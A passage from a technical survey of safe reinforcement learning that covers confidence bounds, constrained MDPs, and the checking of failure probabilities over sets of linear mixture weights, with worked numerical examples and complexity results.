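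Checking a new property requires a new set of regressions, even if the transitions are the same. Liu and colleagues met this limitation when maximising a reward r subject to a limit on a second reward c. Their planner accurately estimates the value of r + λc, where λ is now the weight on the constraint, but this does not determine the value of c alone, so they add a separate least-squares evaluation for c. In a tabular problem, both values could be computed from one estimated kernel. They say that such model-based methods cannot be used for linear MDPs, though Cui and Yang's estimate from anchors is an exception under its stronger assumptions.

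### What needs further assumptions

The check can fail completely if someone chooses the property freely after seeing the data. In the earlier one-feature example, suppose someone labels as unsafe every cell that the robot did not reach in 1,000 transitions. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the checker would certify that the probability of entering an unsafe cell is at most about 0.09, when it is actually at least 0.999. A bound that held for all possible regions at once would prevent this mistake but would be too loose to be useful.

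Properties that require certain transitions to be impossible also cannot be verified. "The robot can never enter the stairwell" is true only if certain probabilities are exactly zero, but the margin β‖φ‖ stays positive for any finite amount of data. Zeros in the ridge estimate only mark next states that are missing from the data, which does not prove that those transitions are impossible.

Requirements without a time limit also often depend on whether the failure probability is exactly zero. If it is one in a million at every step, failure is eventually certain. The error sum doesn't help here because it grows with the number of steps. At a half-width of 0.002, the possible excess reaches 1 after 250 steps.

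A standard model checker takes a complete transition model and can check any property in its language against it. Given the estimate P̂, projected onto the valid kernels, it would return a probability for any such property, but the regression's guarantees would not cover most of those probabilities. Relying on a complete model requires additional structure, such as that of a bilinear MDP.

All of these checks also assume that the process really is linear in the chosen features.

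### Staying within a limit while learning

Collecting data in places the existing data doesn't cover can be dangerous, so research on safe reinforcement learning studies agents that must respect a limit while they learn. Much of this work uses constrained MDPs, in which a policy must keep expected total cost below a limit or, equivalently, expected total utility above a threshold b.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gave the first algorithm for linear MDPs that meets such a constraint in every episode with high probability and still has regret of order √K. The algorithm starts with a known policy whose expected utility exceeds b by at least ξ > 0. Before each episode, it computes a lower bound on the utility of a candidate policy, using a backward recursion that subtracts β‖φ‖. The candidate balances reward against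 utility with a weight λ. If the lower bound is below b even at the largest allowed λ, the agent runs the known safe policy. Otherwise, it uses bisection to search for a small λ that keeps the lower bound at or above b.

The known policy runs at most d³H⁴/ξ² times, up to constants and logarithms. With d = 10, H = 20 and ξ = 1, this is 160 million episodes. The safety guarantee holds from the first episode, but the guarantee on reward becomes informative only after an enormous number of episodes, because the main regret term is H⁴√(d⁵K)/ξ.

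"Zero violation" here means that the constraint holds in expectation. If the constraint limits the failure probability to 5%, an agent could have about 500 accidents in 10,000 episodes without violating it. The guarantee also assumes known features, a utility that is linear in them, a fixed initial state and a single constraint. The bisection search would not carry over directly to several constraints, because λ would become a vector and the search relies on utility increasing with a single λ. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) cites this result for extending guarantees based on a known safe policy to linear function approximation.

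*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) requires the cost of every action to stay below a limit τ at every step. With high probability, its algorithm never breaks this limit. The cost is linear in φ and the agent observes it with noise, so a regression with only d unknowns identifies the safe actions. Estimating the transitions therefore affects only the regret, not the safety guarantee.

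This approach assumes that the agent knows a safe action in every state, which rules out states where every action is unsafe. It also restricts the shape of the feature space. In the simplest case, every point on the straight line between the safe action's features and those of any other action must also be the features of an available action.

The shape matters because the agent maximises over an estimated set of safe actions, and that set depends on the data. Suppose the available actions are the numbers from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1, and the value of an action is the number itself. A slight tightening of the estimated limit can exclude the whole upper range, and the best value then falls from 2/3 to 1/3. If this drop occurs at a different estimate in each state, a list that approximates all possible value functions needs at least |S| entries. The covering argument in a 2021 paper did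 not account for the changing action set, and Roknilamouki and colleagues corrected it. For some feature spaces with gaps, they add an initial phase in which the agent tries only actions close to the known safe one. In a simulation of a car merging into traffic, their algorithm never broke the safety constraint.

Without a known safe policy, the available guarantees allow some violations. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) lets costs and constraints change arbitrarily between episodes and bounds the total violation by order √(d³H⁴K) + √(dH⁵K) + d³H⁴. Episodes that stay within the limit do not offset violations in others. The average violation per episode tends to zero, but any single episode may exceed the limit. The algorithm requires the full cost and constraint functions after each episode, but it does not require a policy that satisfies the constraints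 with room to spare.

With a simulator, violations during learning do no harm, and only the final policy has to meet the limit. Liu and colleagues aim for a slightly stricter threshold than b to absorb the estimation error. For discounted problems, this takes about d²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ζ²) samples, where ε is the allowed loss of reward and ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraint. Allowing a violation of order ε reduces this to d²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). The final policy is a random choice among all the policies computed during learning, and the guarantee applies to their average, so a single policy drawn from them and used permanently may break the limit.

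If the agent must also learn the features, the bounds become weaker. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) proves that regret and total violation grow at most like K^(3/4) if some policy satisfies the constraint with a positive margin. The algorithm uses 2H + 1 trajectories per round, and the total violation excludes any violations on the trajectories used to learn the features.

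## Checking a safety property over a set of mixture weights

In a linear mixture MDP, a checker does not need a new regression for each property. Every θ in the confidence set C ∩ B defines a complete and valid transition kernel, so the usual recursion gives the failure probability for any one θ. The remaining task is to compute the highest failure probability over all θ in the set.

### Mixtures as parametric Markov models

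Under a fixed policy π, a linear mixture MDP becomes a Markov chain with transition probabilities

P_θ(s'|s) = Σ_i θ_i P_i(s'|s,π(s)).

The base models P_i are known, so every entry of the transition matrix is a linear function of the weights. With a fixed policy, the model is therefore a simple case of a parametric Markov chain, which researchers in formal verification have studied for years. If the policy is not fixed, it is a parametric MDP. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) allows the transition probabilities to be any polynomials in a finite set of parameters. The model checkers PRISM and Storm both accept parametric models, as do the specialised tools PARAM and PROPhESY.

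*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) distinguishes feasibility, the problem of deciding whether some parameter value in a region meets a requirement, from verification, the problem of deciding whether every value does. A safety check is a verification problem with C ∩ B as the region.

Suppose two base models give a robot failure chances of 0.01 and 0.05 per step in every state, and let θ be the weight on the model with the higher chance. The robot's failure chance per step is then 0.01 + 0.04θ, and its probability of failing within 20 steps is

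1 − (0.99 − 0.04θ)²⁰.

Without data, θ can be anything from 0 to 1, so this probability can be anywhere from 0.182 to 0.642. If a 95% confidence set restricts θ to between 0.2 and 0.5, the probability is between 0.305 and 0.456. The checker can certify a limit of 0.5, because every member of the set meets it, and reject a limit of 0.3, because no member does. A limit of 0.4 holds only for θ below 0.38, so certifying it requires data that rule out higher values.

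The same set gives ranges for other properties:

| Property | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure within 20 steps | 0.305 | 0.456 |
| Failure within 50 steps | 0.597 | 0.782 |
| At least two failures in 20 steps, with a restart after each | 0.050 | 0.120 |
| Average number of steps to the first failure | 55.6 | 33.3 |

All these ranges are correct whenever the set contains the true θ, so the 95% confidence applies to the whole table at once. It also covers properties and policies chosen after seeing the data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* (Grand-Clément, 2026) includes a version of this fact as an exercise, in which a policy optimised for the worst case over a confidence set achieves at least its worst-case value with probability no lower than the set's confidence level. In the linear MDP check, labelling every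 unvisited cell as unsafe could produce a false certificate. With a set of mixture weights, the checker would compute how likely each kernel in the set is to enter those cells, so the confidence level would still hold if the base models are right.

A transition that is impossible under every base model is also impossible under every mixture of them. So if no base model allows the robot to enter the stairwell, the requirement that it never does so holds over any time horizon. If one base model allows it, the requirement fails for every θ that gives that model positive weight, provided the robot can reach a state where the transition is possible.

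Unlike the backward regression for linear MDPs, this computation depends on the number of states. For one θ, a 20-step check of the warehouse goes through a million states 20 times, which is manageable if each row of the transition matrix has few non-zero entries. But the set contains infinitely many values of θ.

### The worst weights can differ between states

In the 20-step example, a higher θ is worse in every state, so the checker only has to try the two ends of the range. Trying the ends is not always enough. Suppose a robot has to survive two hazards in a row, with chance θ at the first and 1 − θ at the second, so its overall chance of surviving is θ(1 − θ). If θ is between 0.4 and 0.6, the overall chance is 0.24 at both ends of the range and 0.25 in the middle, so a checker that tried only the ends would miss the maximum.

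The endpoints happen to give the lowest survival probability here, so a safety check needs to try only them. But suppose θ(1 − θ) were instead the probability of an accident that requires two faults in a row. A checker that tried only the endpoints would certify a limit of 0.245, although the true probability could be 0.25. Grand-Clément gives another example in which the worst kernel lies in the interior of the set.

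Checking the base models one at a time is even less reliable. The accident probability is zero under each simulator (θ = 0 and θ = 1) but 1/4 under an equal mixture of them. A mixture's probability for any event at the next step lies between the base models' probabilities, but its probability for an event over several steps may fall outside that range. This is because a mixture can follow one simulator at the first step and the other at the second, producing a sequence of events that neither simulator allows.

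### The per-state relaxation

One way to avoid searching for a single worst θ is to let the worst-case weights differ between state-action pairs. This is the per-state relaxation, and UCLK already uses it for planning. Its planning routine, extended value iteration, starts with the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), for every pair and repeats the update

Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ max_{θ∈C∩B} φ_V(s,a)·θ, with V(s) = max_a Q(s,a).

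The maximisation chooses θ separately for each state-action pair, so the combined kernel may not correspond to any single θ. Optimism still holds, because it only requires values at least as high as the true optimal ones. Zhou and colleagues show that stopping after U rounds adds an error of at most 2γ^U. For γ = 0.95 and two million steps, their formula for U gives 351 rounds, which makes this bound about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

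A checker can apply the same idea to the failure probability. For a safe state s and the policy's action a, it computes

ū_h(s) = max_{θ∈C∩B} Σ_i θ_i Σ_{s'} P_i(s'|s,a) ū_{h−1}(s').

As before, ū is 1 in unsafe states and ū_0 is 0 in safe ones. The true θ is among the candidates at every state, and a valid kernel preserves upper bounds, so ū_h(s) is never below the true failure probability. Each maximisation is a convex problem with only d variables.

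The bound can be loose, however. For the two hazards, the relaxation allows a survival chance of 0.4 at both or 0.6 at both, so the range for surviving both becomes 0.16 to 0.36. This contains the true range of 0.24 to 0.25 but is 20 times as wide. The robot's survival probability is at least 0.2 for every θ in the set, but the relaxation cannot confirm this because its lower bound is only 0.16.

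The relaxation loses nothing when the same θ is worst in every state, as in the 20-step example. In other cases, more data can reduce the loss. For example, if θ is known to be between 0.49 and 0.51, the relaxed range is 0.240 to 0.260.

Parameter lifting is a closely related method in formal verification. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) explains that it gives each state its own copy of every parameter, then replaces the parametric chain with an ordinary MDP. The MDP's highest probability of reaching a target is an upper bound on that probability for every parameter value in the region. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) lists parameter lifting among Storm's three methods for parametric models. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019), which is about covering the parameter space, applies it to box-shaped regions and also describes an exact alternative that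 passes the non-linear equations to a constraint solver.

If the relaxed bound is too loose, the checker can split the region and bound each piece separately. For the two hazards, splitting the range of θ into two equal pieces gives 0.20 to 0.30, four pieces give 0.22 to 0.275, and eight give 0.23 to 0.2625. But ten base models have nine free weights, and splitting each into four intervals makes 262,144 boxes. Boxes also fit ellipsoids badly in high dimensions. A nine-dimensional ball fills only about 0.6% of the smallest box around it. UCLK's maximisation avoids this poor fit by working with C ∩ B directly.

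### The difficulty of an exact answer

Splitting becomes slow because the exact problem is hard. Goyal and Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (2018) cites a 2013 proof by Wiesemann and colleagues that finding the policy with the best worst-case performance is strongly NP-hard for general sets of kernels. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in polynomial time. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the result also holds for convex sets.

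Even evaluating one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this with a family of kernels that is itself a linear mixture of deterministic base models. The proof uses discounted rewards, but a small change turns it into a two-step safety check:

1. Take a network of n points, some of which are neighbours. Base model j always moves the system from the start to point j, and from any point i to a state labelled (i,j).
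2. Call the state (i,j) unsafe if i and j are neighbours.
3. Under weights θ, the system reaches (i,j) with probability θ_iθ_j, so the failure probability is the sum of θ_iθ_j over all ordered pairs of neighbours.
4. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the largest value of this sum over the simplex is 1 − 1/k, where k is the size of the largest group of points that are all neighbours of one another.

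Finding k is a standard NP-hard problem. The worst failure probability is 2/3 if k = 3 and 3/4 if k = 4, so a checker that could always decide whether a limit of 0.7 holds could also decide whether the network contains such a group of four. Checking the base models one at a time gives no useful information about k, because each has a failure probability of zero (no point is its own neighbour). The per-state relaxation doesn't either, because it gives 1 as soon as any two points are neighbours.

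Junges and colleagues show that, for parametric chains with general polynomial entries, deciding whether some parameter value meets a threshold is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a root. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists the problem as equally hard for chains without cycles, so a finite time limit does not make the general problem easy.

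For chains with a fixed number of parameters, however, *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019) lists the problem as solvable in polynomial time. An exact check is therefore more realistic for two or three base models than for 50, although the number of states still matters.

A simple backward recursion cannot give the exact answer in general. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that such recursions are guaranteed to work only for sets that let the kernel vary independently between states or between state-action pairs.

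The conflict between states does not arise in a linear MDP if the features are non-negative and sum to one, and each unknown measure can vary independently within its own set of probability distributions. For a given value function, the worst measure for a hidden mode is the one with the worst expected next value, whatever the current state, so the per-state relaxation picks the same measures everywhere. Grand-Clément proves that this relaxation is exact for discounted problems whose rewards do not depend on the next state. In a linear mixture MDP, the worst θ depends on what the base models predict at the current state, so requiring all states to share one θ does make a difference.

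Sharing also affects the search for a safe policy, because early transitions reveal information about later ones. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where p is either 0 or 1. In the worst case, a policy without memory can do no better than choose at random, which reaches the good state half the time. The first outcome reveals p, so a policy that remembers it can choose correctly from then on. A planner that lets p change at every visit would miss this advantage.

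### Certified policies from observed transitions

The set C can remain wide when it is built from value targets. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses the observed transition frequencies instead. Its example is a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, a message gets through with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, with known coefficients v and unknown channel reliabilities θ.

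The method computes a confidence interval [l, u] for each transition formula, pooling data from all transitions that share it. The parameter region is the set of θ that satisfy l ≤ v·θ ≤ u for every formula, where v is the formula's coefficient vector. Suppose the intervals are 0.6 to 0.7 at a position with coefficients (0.5, 0.5) and 0.7 to 0.8 at one with (0.9, 0.1). The probability at an unvisited position with coefficients (0.2, 0.8) must then be between 0.45 and 0.70. A method that learns each transition separately would allow any value from 0 to 1 there.

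The region contains the true θ with at least the chosen confidence, so the worst case over it is a valid bound for any policy and any starting state. Solving the shared problem exactly is hard, so Schnitzer and colleagues replace the region's kernels with larger sets that are easier to handle. They offer several such sets, and the tighter ones take longer to solve. On established benchmarks, their estimates were substantially tighter than those from separate intervals.

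All of this assumes that θ stays the same. For a drone that flies in different weather each day, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, treat each day's conditions as a random draw from an unknown distribution. They do not need to know how the parameters affect the transitions. They train a policy in one group of sampled environments, then use interval estimates to get a lower bound on its performance in each environment of a second group. They take the lowest of these bounds as the guarantee and prove a limit on the probability that the policy's performance in a new environment will fall below it.

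The drone benchmark evaluation used 300 environments, with up to a million flights in each. The guaranteed probability of reaching the target without hitting an obstacle was 0.710, close to the true worst case of 0.711 among the sampled environments. With 99% confidence, at most 2.7% of new environments would fall below the guarantee, and in tests about 0.3% did. This guarantee is weaker than a bound for every θ in a region, but it needs no base models and is less sensitive to rare extreme conditions.

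### Weights that change after training

A robot may also train in one building and work in another, where nobody has collected data. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, model this by keeping the base models fixed and letting the weights move. If the training process has weights θ⁰_h at step h, their uncertainty set for each state-action pair contains all rows of the form

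Σ_i θ_iP_i(·|s,a), with θ in the simplex and D(θ‖θ⁰_h) ≤ ρ.

Here ρ is the size of the shift that the modeller wants to guard against, and D is the total variation distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence or the χ² divergence.

With total variation, the worst case comes from moving up to ρ of the weight from the base models that predict the highest next values to the one that predicts the lowest. Suppose three base models predict next values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 and have weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The expected value is 0.79. With ρ = 0.35, the worst weights are 0.15, 0.4 and 0.45, and the expected value drops to 0.545.

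Backward recursion is exact for Liu and Xu's set because they define the set separately for each state-action pair, which builds in the per-state relaxation. They attribute the recursion's success to the weights changing independently between steps, but that would not be enough by itself. Suppose that at step 2 a robot is equally likely to be in the left or the right corridor, and survives with probability θ on the left and 1 − θ on the right. If both corridors share one θ, the robot survives with probability ½. The per-state relaxation lets each corridor have its own θ, so if each θ can be between 0.4 and 0.6, the survival probability also ranges from 0.4 to 0.6.

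Because the robot meets the two hazards at different steps, letting the weights differ between steps is enough to make 0.16 to 0.36 the true range. The range is therefore too cautious only if the real process keeps the same weights throughout an episode.

The training weights are unknown too, so Liu and Xu's main algorithm takes the worst case over both a confidence set for θ⁰_h and the possible shifts around it. In the confidence set, all state-action pairs within a step share the same weights. The set comes from a regression on indicators of the next state, because value targets caused problems with data coverage in the analysis. The method assumes that the probability of every possible next state is above some minimum.

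After K training episodes, the policy falls short of the best robust policy by at most the following amounts, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

| Measure of shift | Bound |
| --- | --- |
| Total variation | dH²C/√K |
| KL divergence | dH²C·e^{H/ℓ}/(ρ√K) |
| χ² divergence | d(√ρ·H³ + H²)C/√K |

C is larger when the data cover the relevant states poorly. ℓ is an assumed lower bound on a variable in the KL optimisation. With d = 10, H = 20 and C = 1, the total variation bound falls to 1 after 16 million episodes. If ℓ = 1, the exponential factor in the KL bound is about 5 × 10⁸, so this bound is useful only when ℓ is not much smaller than H.

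The main algorithm relies on an optimisation that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Liu and Xu therefore tested a simpler version that treats the estimated weights as exact, so the theorems do not apply to it. Their simulation had five states, 16 actions, three steps and three base models, and they trained on 500 episodes of random actions. The first-step weights were (0, 0.9, 0.1) in training and (q, 1 − q, 0) in testing, with q between 0 and 1. The reward of ordinary policies fell sharply as q grew, and the robust policies did better when the shift was large.

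Many of these tests used shifts that the sets were not meant to cover. With total variation and ρ = 0.35, the set around the training weights includes the test weights only for q up to 0.35. The KL and χ² sets exclude them for every positive q, because those sets cannot give weight to a base model that had zero weight in training. The results are encouraging, but the environment is tiny and the base models are exactly right. Liu and Xu leave open what happens when the base models are wrong.

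### Wrong base models

When C ∩ B is empty, a sign that the base models may be wrong, UCLK keeps the initial value of 1/(1 − γ) for every state-action pair. A checker needs a similar rule because "all members of the set are safe" is true of an empty set, so it might otherwise certify any property. The cautious choice is to report a failure probability of 1.

The set can be non-empty even when the base models are wrong. Suppose two base models give an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 in both state A and state B, but the event's true probability is 0.38 in A and 0.62 in B. No single weight fits both states. If the event occurs in 1,900 of 5,000 trials in A and 3,100 of 5,000 in B, the pooled frequency is 0.5, and Hoeffding's inequality puts the weight on the second model between 0.477 and 0.523. Every weight in this narrow set gives the event a probability of about 0.5 in both states, which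 is wrong by about 0.12 in each.

A regression ellipsoid has the same weakness, because its radius depends on the amount of data and not on how well the model fits. Separate intervals for the two states would reveal the problem. With the 5% error probability split between them, state A requires a weight between 0.265 and 0.335 and state B requires one between 0.665 and 0.735, so no weight satisfies both. With separate intervals, the region that Schnitzer and colleagues build from transition intervals would therefore be empty, but pooling transitions with the same formula would hide the conflict again.

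If the base models are only slightly wrong, the checker can still get a valid bound. Suppose that for some weights θ°, every row of the mixture is within total variation distance ξ of the real row. Replacing one row with the other changes the expectation of any function with values between 0 and 1 by at most ξ. Over H steps these changes add up, so the failure probability under θ° differs from the real one by at most Hξ. With H = 20, this bound is 0.04 for ξ = 0.002 and 0.2 for ξ = 0.01.

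Besides adding Hξ to the bound, the check needs a larger confidence set, because the original set may not contain θ°. The data come from the real process, so regression targets between 0 and 1 each have a bias of up to ξ relative to θ°. Over n observations, these biases can move the centre of the ellipsoid by up to ξ√n in the norm ‖·‖_Σ, so the radius has to grow from β to β + ξ√n. For value targets between 0 and H, the extra term is H times larger.

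The larger radius adds ξ√(n/m) to the error bound in a direction with m effective observations out of n total. With ξ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, this term is 0.01 if every observation is informative about that direction, but 0.1 if only 100 are. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not reduce the term, because n and m grow together.

Both corrections matter in the 20-step example. Suppose the range of 0.2 to 0.5 for θ came from an event elsewhere whose probabilities under the two base models differ by 0.04. With ξ = 0.002, the range has to widen by 0.002/0.04 = 0.05 on each side, becoming 0.15 to 0.55. This raises the highest failure probability from 0.456 to 0.478, and adding Hξ = 0.04 brings it to 0.518, so the checker can no longer certify the limit of 0.5.

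The modeller has to supply ξ. Fresh data can test the predicted probabilities of particular events, and a failed prediction shows that ξ is too small. But for unvisited states, ξ is an assumption about the simulators.
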